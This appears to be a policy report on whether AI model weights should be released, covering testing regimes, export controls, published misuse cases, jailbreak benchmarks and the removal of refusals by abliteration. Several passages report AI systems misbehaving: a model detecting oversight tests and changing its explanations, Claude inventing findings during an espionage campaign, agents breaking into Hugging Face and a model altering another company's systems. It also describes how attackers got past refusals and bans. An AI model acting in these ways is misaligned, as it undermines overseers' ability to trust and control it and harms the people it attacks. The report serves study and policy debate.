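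Much of the letter is about lower prices, choice of supplier and control over one's own data. These benefits are not directly related to misuse, and anyone deciding on a release has to weigh them separately. Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that the size of the economic benefits was largely undocumented. The signatories also defended distillation as a widely used technique, but accepted that companies have legitimate concerns about unlawful copying. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, called this support for distillation the one surprising part of the letter.

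In a reply three days after the letter's date, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that a ban on Chinese models would do little against criminals, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The two sides therefore disagree more about what should happen when a model is dangerous than about open weights in general.

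The signatories got much of what they wanted, at least for a time. The administration backed off its plans and left open models out of its August AI framework, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

### Dangers inside AI companies

In his reply to Amodei, Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and writes as antirez, said he believes AI could cause human extinction but considers open weights the mildest of its risks. He thinks the first serious incident will probably happen inside a frontier laboratory, when staff are testing a new model or misjudge its power. He cites the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an early example.

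He also expects closed models to leak, because a model is a few terabytes of data that one person with access and bad intentions could copy. He argues that open models come out only after testing, and after similarly capable models have been available through an API for some time.

Of these dangers, a leak bears most directly on misuse, because the case for closure assumes that the weights stay private. Meta's LLaMA weights did leak, though Meta had already given them to outside researchers. Still, a closed model with a 10 per cent chance of leaking in its first six months would have a 90 per cent chance of staying private for that period, whereas publication would make the weights public for certain. A thief might also share a stolen copy with only a few people, though those few could be especially dangerous if the thief worked for a hostile state.

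Publishing weights would not prevent an accident during internal testing. Developers test a model before they release it in any form, so both Moonshot and OpenAI face this danger. Sanfilippo proposes a joint safety organisation, with experts from around the world, so that no company judges the safety of its own models alone. Governments could set up such a body and still worry about what criminals download, because the risks inside companies don't cancel those outside.

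Sanfilippo's point about timing is stronger. If an open model appears after closed models of similar ability, it adds less to what a determined attacker could already get, especially if jailbreaks work. This supports releasing the weights of models that are behind the frontier, but it gives no reason to release those of the most capable model first.

### Concentration of power

Sanfilippo's broadest objection is that a few chief executives are making choices for all of humanity, though nobody selected them to. Kapoor and colleagues argue more narrowly that the developer of a closed model alone decides what it will do for everyone who uses it, while people with open weights can set different limits. The AI Frontiers essay warns of "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies must rent essential tools from a handful of companies. Tse and colleagues add that open weights let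 people in poorer countries study and adapt advanced models, including for languages that large companies neglect.

Governments can use this concentration too. In June 2026, the Trump administration effectively forced Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, citing security concerns, according to Forlini. Customers who relied on those models had no copy of the weights to use instead. Released weights can't be recalled, which makes a dangerous release hard to correct but also protects users from a company or government that wants to take a model away.

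Most of the case for releasing weights concerns benefits other than preventing misuse. Someone could accept all five premises of the case for closed weights and still favour release because they fear a monopoly more than criminal misuse. But the owners of a closed model could also misuse it, and the classifiers and account bans that restrain customers might not restrain them.

Published weights may spread power less widely than advocates hope. Running a model as large as Kimi K3 takes data-centre hardware, and Kapoor and colleagues expected open models to do little about concentration among suppliers of computing and chips. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and the AI Frontiers essay concedes that those companies may give their models away only for a time. It reports that Meta, long a champion of open models, had suggested it might keep its most capable future ones closed.

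Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their six steps provide no way to weigh such benefits against marginal risk. If a developer waits six months to release a model's weights, users depend on closed providers for that time but then have the model for good. But if open models always trail closed ones by six months, anyone who needs the best model will always depend on a closed provider. How much that matters depends on how often an older model is good enough.

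## The case for deciding by testing each model

Keeping a weak model closed prevents very little misuse, but publishing a very dangerous one could do lasting harm. Supporters of a third view would therefore test each sufficiently capable model for dangerous abilities before its release and use the results to decide whether to publish its weights.

People who download a model can remove its safeguards, so testers have to measure what the model can do without them. A hosted service keeps its classifiers and account bans, so the same model could be safe enough to offer as a service but too dangerous to release as open weights. Deciding by testing each model will probably block more open-weight releases as models improve, though it does not favour closed models in principle.

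Testers also need the developer's help. When the non-profit SaferAI compared the open-weight GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Opus refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. Refusals show that the safeguards work, but not what the model could do without them. To measure that, testers need the developer to give them a version that doesn't refuse.

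DeepSeek adopted a release rule of this kind on 3 December 2026. It compares each new model with existing ones in four areas: cyber attack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company rates a model separately in each area, so it can be in the top tier for cyber attack and the bottom tier for chemical and biological risks.

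| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Extra analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by a company committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and documented evidence that the remaining risk is well below the company's "red lines" |

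DeepSeek runs its tests of models it may publish without the safeguards of its own service, but this alone does not remove the models' refusal training. OpenAI went further by testing a version of gpt-oss deliberately made dangerous. DeepSeek also judges its own models. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the committee draws its members from the company's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and invites outside experts when necessary.

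### Amodei's statement of July 2026

Dario Amodei wants governments to make testing compulsory. Anthropic published his reply to the July open letter on 27 July 2026, after some people accused the company of wanting a ban on open models to protect its business.

Of the two "nightmare scenarios" Amodei described, his main concern is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for permanent military superiority or severe repression. Open weights matter little in this scenario, because the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services.

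His second concern is that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models will be seriously misaligned, pursuing aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may increase these risks because developers lose control of a model once they release its weights.

A ban on American companies' use of Chinese models would address neither concern. It would not stop the Chinese government from building models for itself, and a criminal who wanted an open model could still download it. Amodei proposed three other measures:

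- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. Amodei argues that China makes too few chips to overtake the United States without American ones.
- Governments should deter large-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. He thinks it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it.
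- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

Only the last measure makes release depend on a test. The other two would apply no matter how safe a Chinese model turned out to be, and they mainly address his concern about state power.

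Amodei wrote that the extra risk of open models should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". But he already worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defences would take years even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, went further and said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* The two positions are compatible only if the tests are meant to determine how large the extra risk is and whether it is small enough to accept.

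Anthropic has a lot of money at stake. Cybernews reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90 per cent by moving 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open models. A ban would have protected Anthropic from that competition, so Amodei's opposition to a ban counts against the simplest form of the accusation. But chip controls and action against distillation would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals, and developers that give their weights away may find mandatory tests harder to afford.

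Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of these safety views are "very genuinely held", but that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI are commercially vulnerable (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). This is a good reason to have someone other than these companies write the tests, but it does not show that testing is a bad idea.

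### Earlier official positions

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights yet. It recommended collecting and evaluating evidence of the risks while keeping the ability to act later. NTIA credited open weights with bringing less wealthy groups into AI research and reducing the market control of a few large developers.

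Like Amodei's position, this makes the answer depend on evidence. But much of the evidence from monitoring comes after release, when officials can use it only for later models, while testing before release can prevent the release of the first dangerous model.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also treats models differently according to their risk. It excuses developers of open-source general-purpose models from some paperwork, unless the models have "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can designate other models. Whether or not they publish the weights, developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

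The Act leaves the testing to the developer and does not require a regulator's approval before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on regulating open-weight models in the EU and elsewhere, warns that current rules are not equipped for models that nobody can recall and whose safeguards users can bypass.

### What American officials test

American officials have examined some open models after release, but their programme for testing models before release reportedly excludes open ones. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the testing. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that five American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, let CAISI test models before release. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then. The agreements are voluntary, and no law makes CAISI permanent.

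President Trump ordered a broader voluntary programme in June 2026. Companies would give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August, officials discussed the finished framework with the companies. It covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempts American open models, according to people familiar with it cited in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that Chinese open models are exempt too.

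Both reports rely on unnamed sources. Outsiders could not check them against the framework because the White House had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. CAISI assesses Chinese open models after they are released. In May it estimated that DeepSeek V4-Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Such assessments can warn users and defenders but come too late to stop a release.

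In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, Georgetown University lecturer MacCarthy (2026) calls the exemption for open-weight models short-sighted. During security tests, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that publishing the weights is no reason for Meta to test the new model less rigorously.

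Testers can remove an open model's safeguards before testing it. This responds directly to some people's objection that testing open models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies less directly that closed models can also lose their safeguards, through fine-tuning or distillation.

### What the law can reach after publication

The government has much more control over a hosted model than over one with open weights. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards.

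Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, but "only at the right chokepoints". These are places where many users depend on a few companies that a government can regulate.

| Point of control | What a government can do | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites | Order them to remove the files | Copies people already have, and sites abroad |
| Cloud providers | Forbid them to run a banned model | Foreign providers, private hardware, and customers who hide what they run |
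| Chips | Restrict sales, which limits who can train or run large models | Chips already sold or smuggled, and models small enough for ordinary computers |

MacCarthy relies on the first two. He argues that people generally get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law can reach all of these companies. In his view, a ban would push a dangerous model underground, where fewer people would find it. The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, counters that weights spread around the world in minutes and that "bad actors abroad would simply download them".

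Each is right about some users. A criminal who cannot afford the hardware for Kimi K3 has to rent it from a cloud provider, which might notice the misuse. A well-funded state can use its own machines. Small models are the easiest to run and don't need a cloud provider, so legal control over them is weakest.

Chip controls are more useful before publication, because they can slow the training of the next model. But critics say cutting off American sales mainly helps China's own chip industry grow, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*.

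American export rules have tended not to cover published weights. A January 2025 rule controlled some closed weights but excluded those that anyone could download, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The Trump administration later moved to rescind the rule. An essay in Just Security argues that controls on open models would require developers to check each user's identity, which would end open access while doing little about misuse within the United States.

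A rule against publishing untested models might also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections.

### Who sets the threshold

Someone has to decide which models are capable enough to test and which results should prevent publication. The American framework's criterion is reportedly "state-of-the-art" hacking ability. Ramkumar's sources said companies and officials could interpret that differently, and they expected the framework to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta.

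A threshold tied to the best current models also rises as those models improve. A model that needed tests in April could be exempt by December because others had overtaken it, even though it was just as dangerous. DeepSeek's lowest tier has this weakness because the strongest open model keeps improving. The EU's threshold for training compute is fixed, but distillation can produce a capable model with less compute, so a dangerous distilled model might fall below the threshold and escape the rules unless the Commission designated it individually.

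Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, said that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials finished it. This objection is stronger against a fixed list of benchmarks than against a threshold based on what a model can do. A threshold such as "can break into a well-defended network without human help" would remain meaningful even if officials had to replace the test for it every few months.

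### Whether tests find the worst case

A test shows what the testers got a model to do, and someone else may later get it to do more. The American programme allows at most 30 days for testing, while people who download the weights can work on them for years with better tools and further training. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 50 points on some scale, and testers get it to 40, so it passes. If later fine-tuning adds 15 points, the model reaches 55 and is dangerous despite having passed.

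Models may also behave differently in tests than in use. Tom's Hardware reports that when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's ability to evade oversight, the model began to detect that it was being watched and changed its explanations. A model that hid its abilities in the same way could score misleadingly low.

Regulators can respond by requiring a safety margin. In the invented example, a limit of 30 points would have kept the model unpublished. DeepSeek requires a margin for its top tier, but its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. Nobody knows how large the margin needs to be. Selling access before publishing the weights would also give developers more time to learn what users can do with a model, though Moonshot's twelve days with Kimi K3.1 Pro were probably too few.

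Tests can also overstate danger. MacCarthy describes a researcher at the non-profit CivAI who asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. This shows that the model no longer refused such requests, but not that its instructions would work. A wide margin and crude tests would together keep some harmless models from the public.

### Developers in countries that do not take part

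A rule that required only American developers to pass tests could stop Amazon from publishing a model like Ergo but would leave China's stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro available to everyone. According to a second essay in Just Security, shutting down American open-weight development would send users around the world to Chinese models without slowing China. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* notes that a country banning open weights also has to stop its citizens from downloading models published elsewhere, which could divide the internet.

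Amodei accepts that testing has to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because an epidemic would threaten it too. MacCarthy would make safety tests a condition of selling any model in the United States, which would give Chinese companies a reason to take part. But a company that gives its weights away can do without American customers more easily than one that sells access.

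There are some signs of movement in China. Besides DeepSeek's policy, Actualno reports that Alibaba and Tencent have released models with reduced offensive cyber abilities. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets a Chinese proposal for new export controls as a signal that Beijing could cut off the supply of open models.

Chinese companies still rarely test their models for safety, or at least rarely publish the results. According to Actualno, the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety-test results for about 31 of 857 models (3.6 per cent) from nine leading Chinese companies. An agreement would not need to cover every developer, because few companies can train a model near the frontier. Distillation could let more companies do so by making such models cheaper to build.

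## How well safeguards on closed models stop misuse

The case for keeping models closed depends on premise 1, that developers' controls stop a substantial share of misuse. The best controls seem to stop many crude attempts and hinder skilled ones, but nobody appears to have published what share they stop. Companies report the attackers they caught, and outside researchers report how easily they bypassed the safeguards in their own tests.

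### What each layer can catch

Providers of closed models usually apply several controls to a request. A classifier may screen the request before it reaches the model, the model may refuse, and another classifier can check the answer. If the answer reaches the user, the provider may still have a record of it, and its investigators can look for patterns across days or accounts. They can then ban the user, warn victims and the authorities, and use what they learned to improve the classifiers.

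| Layer | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Openly harmful requests | Harmful work that looks harmless one request at a time |
| Classifiers | Topics the developer has chosen to block, even if the model would have answered | Other topics, and research with both peaceful and military uses |
| Account monitoring | Patterns that no single request reveals | Users whose traffic the provider does not store, or who hide among another customer's requests |
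| Bans | Further use of a known account | People who open new accounts or use stolen ones |
| Reports to authorities, victims and other companies | Harm beyond the provider's own service | Anyone the provider has not noticed |

Several imperfect layers of safeguards can provide strong protection if they miss different requests. If three layers each miss one harmful request in five and their mistakes are unrelated, only one harmful request in 125 gets past all three. But the mistakes are often related, because a harmful request that resembles ordinary programming is hard for both the model and the classifiers to detect.

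Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user in Iran who was building software to spy on other Iranians. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user worked in smaller sessions that revealed less of the purpose. Account monitoring exists partly to catch such cases, but it takes longer than a refusal.

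### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it named GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

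Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing an attack, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its work.

Claude's trained refusals failed because the operators lied about who they were and what the work was for. Anthropic's monitoring eventually caught the campaign because the activity was so sustained. The company banned accounts over the following ten days as it identified them, and told the authorities and some of the affected organisations. It did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long the attackers had before the first ban.

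Banning the group's accounts may not have ended the break-ins. Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to victims' systems to other teams, who could carry on without Claude.

### The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report

Anthropic published its next large account of misuse on 10 September 2026. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and weapons software. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so the cases are not a sample of ordinary misuse.

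The cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of unauthorised distillation, none involved Fable or the Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards or a vetted list of customers. This is encouraging but weak evidence that those safeguards work. Fable went on sale only in June 2026 and was off the market for part of that month, so attackers had much less time to misuse it and Anthropic had less time to notice.

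The most serious espionage case is GTG-20006. Anthropic considers its evidence consistent with public reports linking the operators to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. They targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and were especially interested in military drones. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the software kit for a drone's vision system. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

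According to Anthropic, the operators used AI at nearly every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product recognised their malware, their AI agents altered it until the product no longer recognised it. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) presents these claims as allegations. Microsoft had described the group's attacks through hotel Wi-Fi in July, which supports the claim that those attacks happened, but Anthropic's own records are the main evidence of what Claude contributed.

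Anthropic gives no start or end date for the operation. It is more specific about some of the other cases.

| Case | Claude models named | Known duration | What stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | None individually | Not given | Anthropic's disruption, by a date it does not give |
| Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group | None individually | About three weeks on one stolen key | Account bans |
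| A French-speaking hacktivist | None individually | A month, entirely on stolen keys | Anthropic's disruption |
| Chikungunya virus research | None | Still active weeks after the first bans in May 2026 | A classifier blocked the first requests found |
| Bird flu research | Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5 | Several weeks | Classifiers kept the work on weak models, then a ban |
| Research on the smallpox virus family | Opus 5 | About an hour for one grant application | A ban, after Claude had written it |
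| Venom research | None | Not given | A ban in May 2026 |
| Toxin research | None | Not given, but it included quarterly reports | A ban in May 2026 |

The keys in the table are API keys, which work like passwords and let a program use a customer's paid account. They make bans less effective because the attacker's requests appear to come from a legitimate customer. The hacktivist, working alone, got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets, mainly European political parties and related organisations. Anthropic stopped the campaign only after many people's data had been stolen and published.

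### The biological cases

Anthropic did not name the researchers or their countries, and it does not claim that they intended harm. All five cases involved working scientists whose research had peaceful uses, so some may not count as misuse if that means deliberate harm. But the scientists or the services they used broke Anthropic's rules on who may have access, and several of them concealed what they were doing.

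In the first case, a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military institute alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could make it more dangerous. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that sold dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. The platform's developer also arranged for another company's more permissive model to answer requests that Claude would refuse.

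The classifiers worked better against the bird flu researcher, who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. They blocked this kind of work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest. Anthropic judged that Claude's help was limited and mainly clerical, such as help with data analysis and study design. This is the company's own assessment, but it is consistent with what these older models could do.

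In the smallpox-family case, a much stronger model, Opus 5, drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the main hypothesis and the experimental design. The classifiers allowed the work because its stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers, so its activity did not show who had made the request.

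The classifiers also let most of the venom and toxin research through, as Anthropic had intended. It designed them to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these researchers were experts studying new compounds. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably detect an expert's intent, and that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities is to vet the users.

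### What companies cannot count

The reports show that people misused closed models for serious operations, and that Anthropic detected some of this misuse and cut off access. They cover only the operations Anthropic noticed, so readers can't tell from them how much it missed.

Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026) covers a larger set of Anthropic's cases, 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These are only the accounts on which the company had enough detail. The count doesn't measure the share of misusers that Anthropic caught. Even if the 832 were every account it caught, they would be 83 per cent of the total if 1,000 accounts had misused Claude in this way, but 8 per cent if 10,000 had.

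Trends are also hard to interpret. Users Anthropic rated medium or high risk made up 33 per cent of the cases in the first half of that year and 56 per cent in the second. The share may have risen because attackers became more capable, or it may have risen because Anthropic got better at finding the capable ones.

Safeguards don't catch all misuse, and providers sometimes learn of it from outsiders. A Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic was using Claude to prepare radio broadcasts every day, and Anthropic first identified it after a tip from investigators who study the Wagner mercenary group. In another case, a local police unit and a state security office in China used Claude to monitor dissidents. Anthropic acknowledges that in one part of that operation, Claude complied across many sessions and no safeguard intervened.

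Refusing a request may not prevent the harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user connected with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The reports also described running AI models, especially Chinese ones, on the organisation's own computers. OpenAI found online activity consistent with some of the user's claims, but the status reports were its main evidence.

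Each company mostly sees activity on its own service, a limit Anthropic acknowledged in its report on GTG-1002. An attacker who uses three providers may look like a minor user to each. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of both Gemini and other companies' tools, and it also finds attackers moving to groups of AI agents that work with little supervision.

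These companies also choose what to publish. A detailed report makes them look vigilant and supports the case for the closed access they sell, but it also embarrasses them by showing what customers did with their models. Outsiders cannot check whether the selection is fair because they cannot see the underlying conversations.

Nobody can compile a misuse report for private copies of open-weight models, so a long list of attacks using Claude and a short list using Kimi would be weak evidence of which model criminals use more.

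### Independent tests

Outside testers can attack safeguards themselves instead of relying on the cases a company chose to publish. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the non-profit research group FAR.AI, compares four closed models under the same conditions. FAR.AI sent the models several hundred thousand prompts and looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as reusable attacks that succeed on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area.

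FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It also estimated how much an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would have to spend to find one. For Grok, the estimate was $58 for a jailbreak that worked in every area tested and $24 for one limited to cyber attack. For Gemini, it was under $300. For Fable and Sol, it was more than $14,000, if one exists.

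The dollar figures are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also tested only some of the known kinds of attack, so Fable and Sol may have weaknesses it did not look for. On the other hand, a real attacker would have to send all those prompts without getting banned.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says its experts found vulnerabilities in every system they tested, but needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks*, by Davies of AISI, appears to describe the same improvement, with the time needed rising from ten minutes to seven hours. Davies credits such gains to investment in safeguards. More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak, with capability accounting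 for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance.

Seven hours of expert work would put off a casual user and many amateurs, but a state agency could easily supply it. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, other people can use it until the provider notices.

Providers of closed models can fix weaknesses in their safeguards after release. Soon after Fable 5 launched, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, which led to export controls that took the model off the market in June. According to CybersecAsia's *New AI jailbreak techniques expose limits of safety defenses prompt industry response*, Anthropic brought Fable back with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks that jailbreak more than 99 per cent of the time. AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within hours, and OpenAI added more detection systems to its next model, GPT-5.6. Sol, a version of GPT-5.6,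 was one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's tests.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026; Gleave runs FAR.AI) agree that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. But they say researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one, so some weaknesses stay open longer than necessary. Criminals have no reason to report the jailbreaks they find, so providers have to discover those by monitoring.

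### Whether imperfect controls are worth having

Critics of closed models can point to this as evidence that the safeguards fail. Spies and criminals used Claude for weeks at a time, banned users returned within days, and testers eventually broke every system AISI examined. Critics argue that if a determined attacker can get what they want from a closed model, keeping the weights private mainly inconveniences honest users.

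Defenders of closed models reply that an incomplete control can still be useful, because it can make attacks harder, expose the attacker and be improved after a failure. The bird flu case supports them, since the classifiers left the researcher with much weaker help. So does the failure of a Russian-speaking criminal group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020. The group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, trying more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that was not yet public, all of which failed.

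The extra cost deters some attackers more than others. An amateur might give up if a jailbreak cost $14,000. GTG-50020 had demanded or hoped to earn between $1.5 million and $2.5 million from one data theft, so it could treat $14,000 as an ordinary business expense. The controls are therefore likely to prevent more misuse by people with little money or skill than by states and organised criminals. That is still valuable for biological weapons, where one of the main fears is that a model will give novices abilities they would otherwise lack.

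Monitoring closed models can help expose attackers, but not in every case. It let Anthropic warn victims of GTG-1002 and pass information about the chikungunya platform to governments and other AI companies. But stolen access keys and resellers can hide a user's identity, and providers agree not to keep some business customers' conversations. Anthropic now argues that it needs to keep some data and check users better, which would strengthen monitoring but reduce customers' privacy.

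The critics' best evidence is that refused users go elsewhere. The chikungunya platform switched models automatically, and the campaign against Japan's prime minister apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused. Strong safeguards on Fable do little to stop someone whose task Grok 4.5 can do equally well. Premise 1 therefore depends on the safeguards of every developer with a sufficiently capable model, and FAR.AI's results suggest that in July 2026 some closed models had safeguards too weak to stop even an attack requiring few resources. This is a reason for those companies to improve their safeguards. It supports publishing a stronger model's weights only if attackers could already get the same abilities from those closed models.

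### The figure nobody has measured

Knowing what share of serious misuse attempts the controls block would do much to settle the dispute. An attempt is serious if the person or group behind it has a real chance of causing major harm. It should count as blocked only if the controls stopped it before the harm occurred, which would exclude the case of the hacktivist whom Anthropic stopped after a month.

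The figure also has to exclude attacks that people go on to carry out with another model. In the earlier invented example, the developer's controls stopped 60 attacks a month. If half of those attacks then succeeded with another model, the controls would have prevented only 30. Keeping the model closed would still help during the lag, but only half as much.

No developer or independent tester appears to have published a figure for how well safeguards stop real attackers. The developers' own tests of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra come closest, but their results depend on which attacks the testers chose. The tests don't measure how many real attackers use better attacks than the testers did, or what real attackers do after a refusal.

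A company could better estimate the share of misuse it stops by hiring outside teams to run realistic but harmless operations from ordinary accounts, without telling its own investigators. If the teams ran 100 operations and the company stopped 40 before they reached their goal, 40 per cent would be a first estimate for attackers of similar skill. The company would need separate estimates for amateurs and state-level attackers. It would also have to report how many legitimate users the same controls turned away, since it could easily improve its score by blocking more requests. Real attackers may behave in ways the teams did not think of, so the true share could be lower.

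## Whether safeguards can survive in released weights

Premise 2 of the case for closed models is that people who download a model's weights can remove its safeguards. The evidence strongly supports this for trained refusals. It is less clear whether the premise holds for a newer approach that keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, which has had some success in biology.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

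A model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it processes huge amounts of text. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests, which changes when it answers but leaves the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that compares such later training to a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

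Someone who holds the weights can recover the answers a model was trained to refuse without teaching it anything new. Refusal training and similar methods have rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps of fine-tuning meant to undo them, where a step is one round of small changes to the weights. A company can even weaken a model's refusals by accident when it fine-tunes the model on harmless documents.

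Removing a model's refusals used to take an expert. Free software now automates abliteration, a method of removing them, and can finish in a few minutes, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a May 2026 NPR story on WXXI News. Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice sells AI security, said a $400 laptop was enough, but that can only be true of small models.

Anthropic tried abliteration on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. The original model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. After abliteration, it refused only 6 per cent of them, and the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash refused 14 per cent. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that the altered model could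 still do most of its normal tasks. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if open models look unsafe. But its result agrees with the academic research, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can repeat the test.

Tom's Hardware points out that running an altered copy of GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion weights, still takes a great deal of computing power. That requirement will stop more amateurs than organised criminals.

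### How many altered models there are

WXXI News reported that Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026. CBS News put the number above 8,000 by October.

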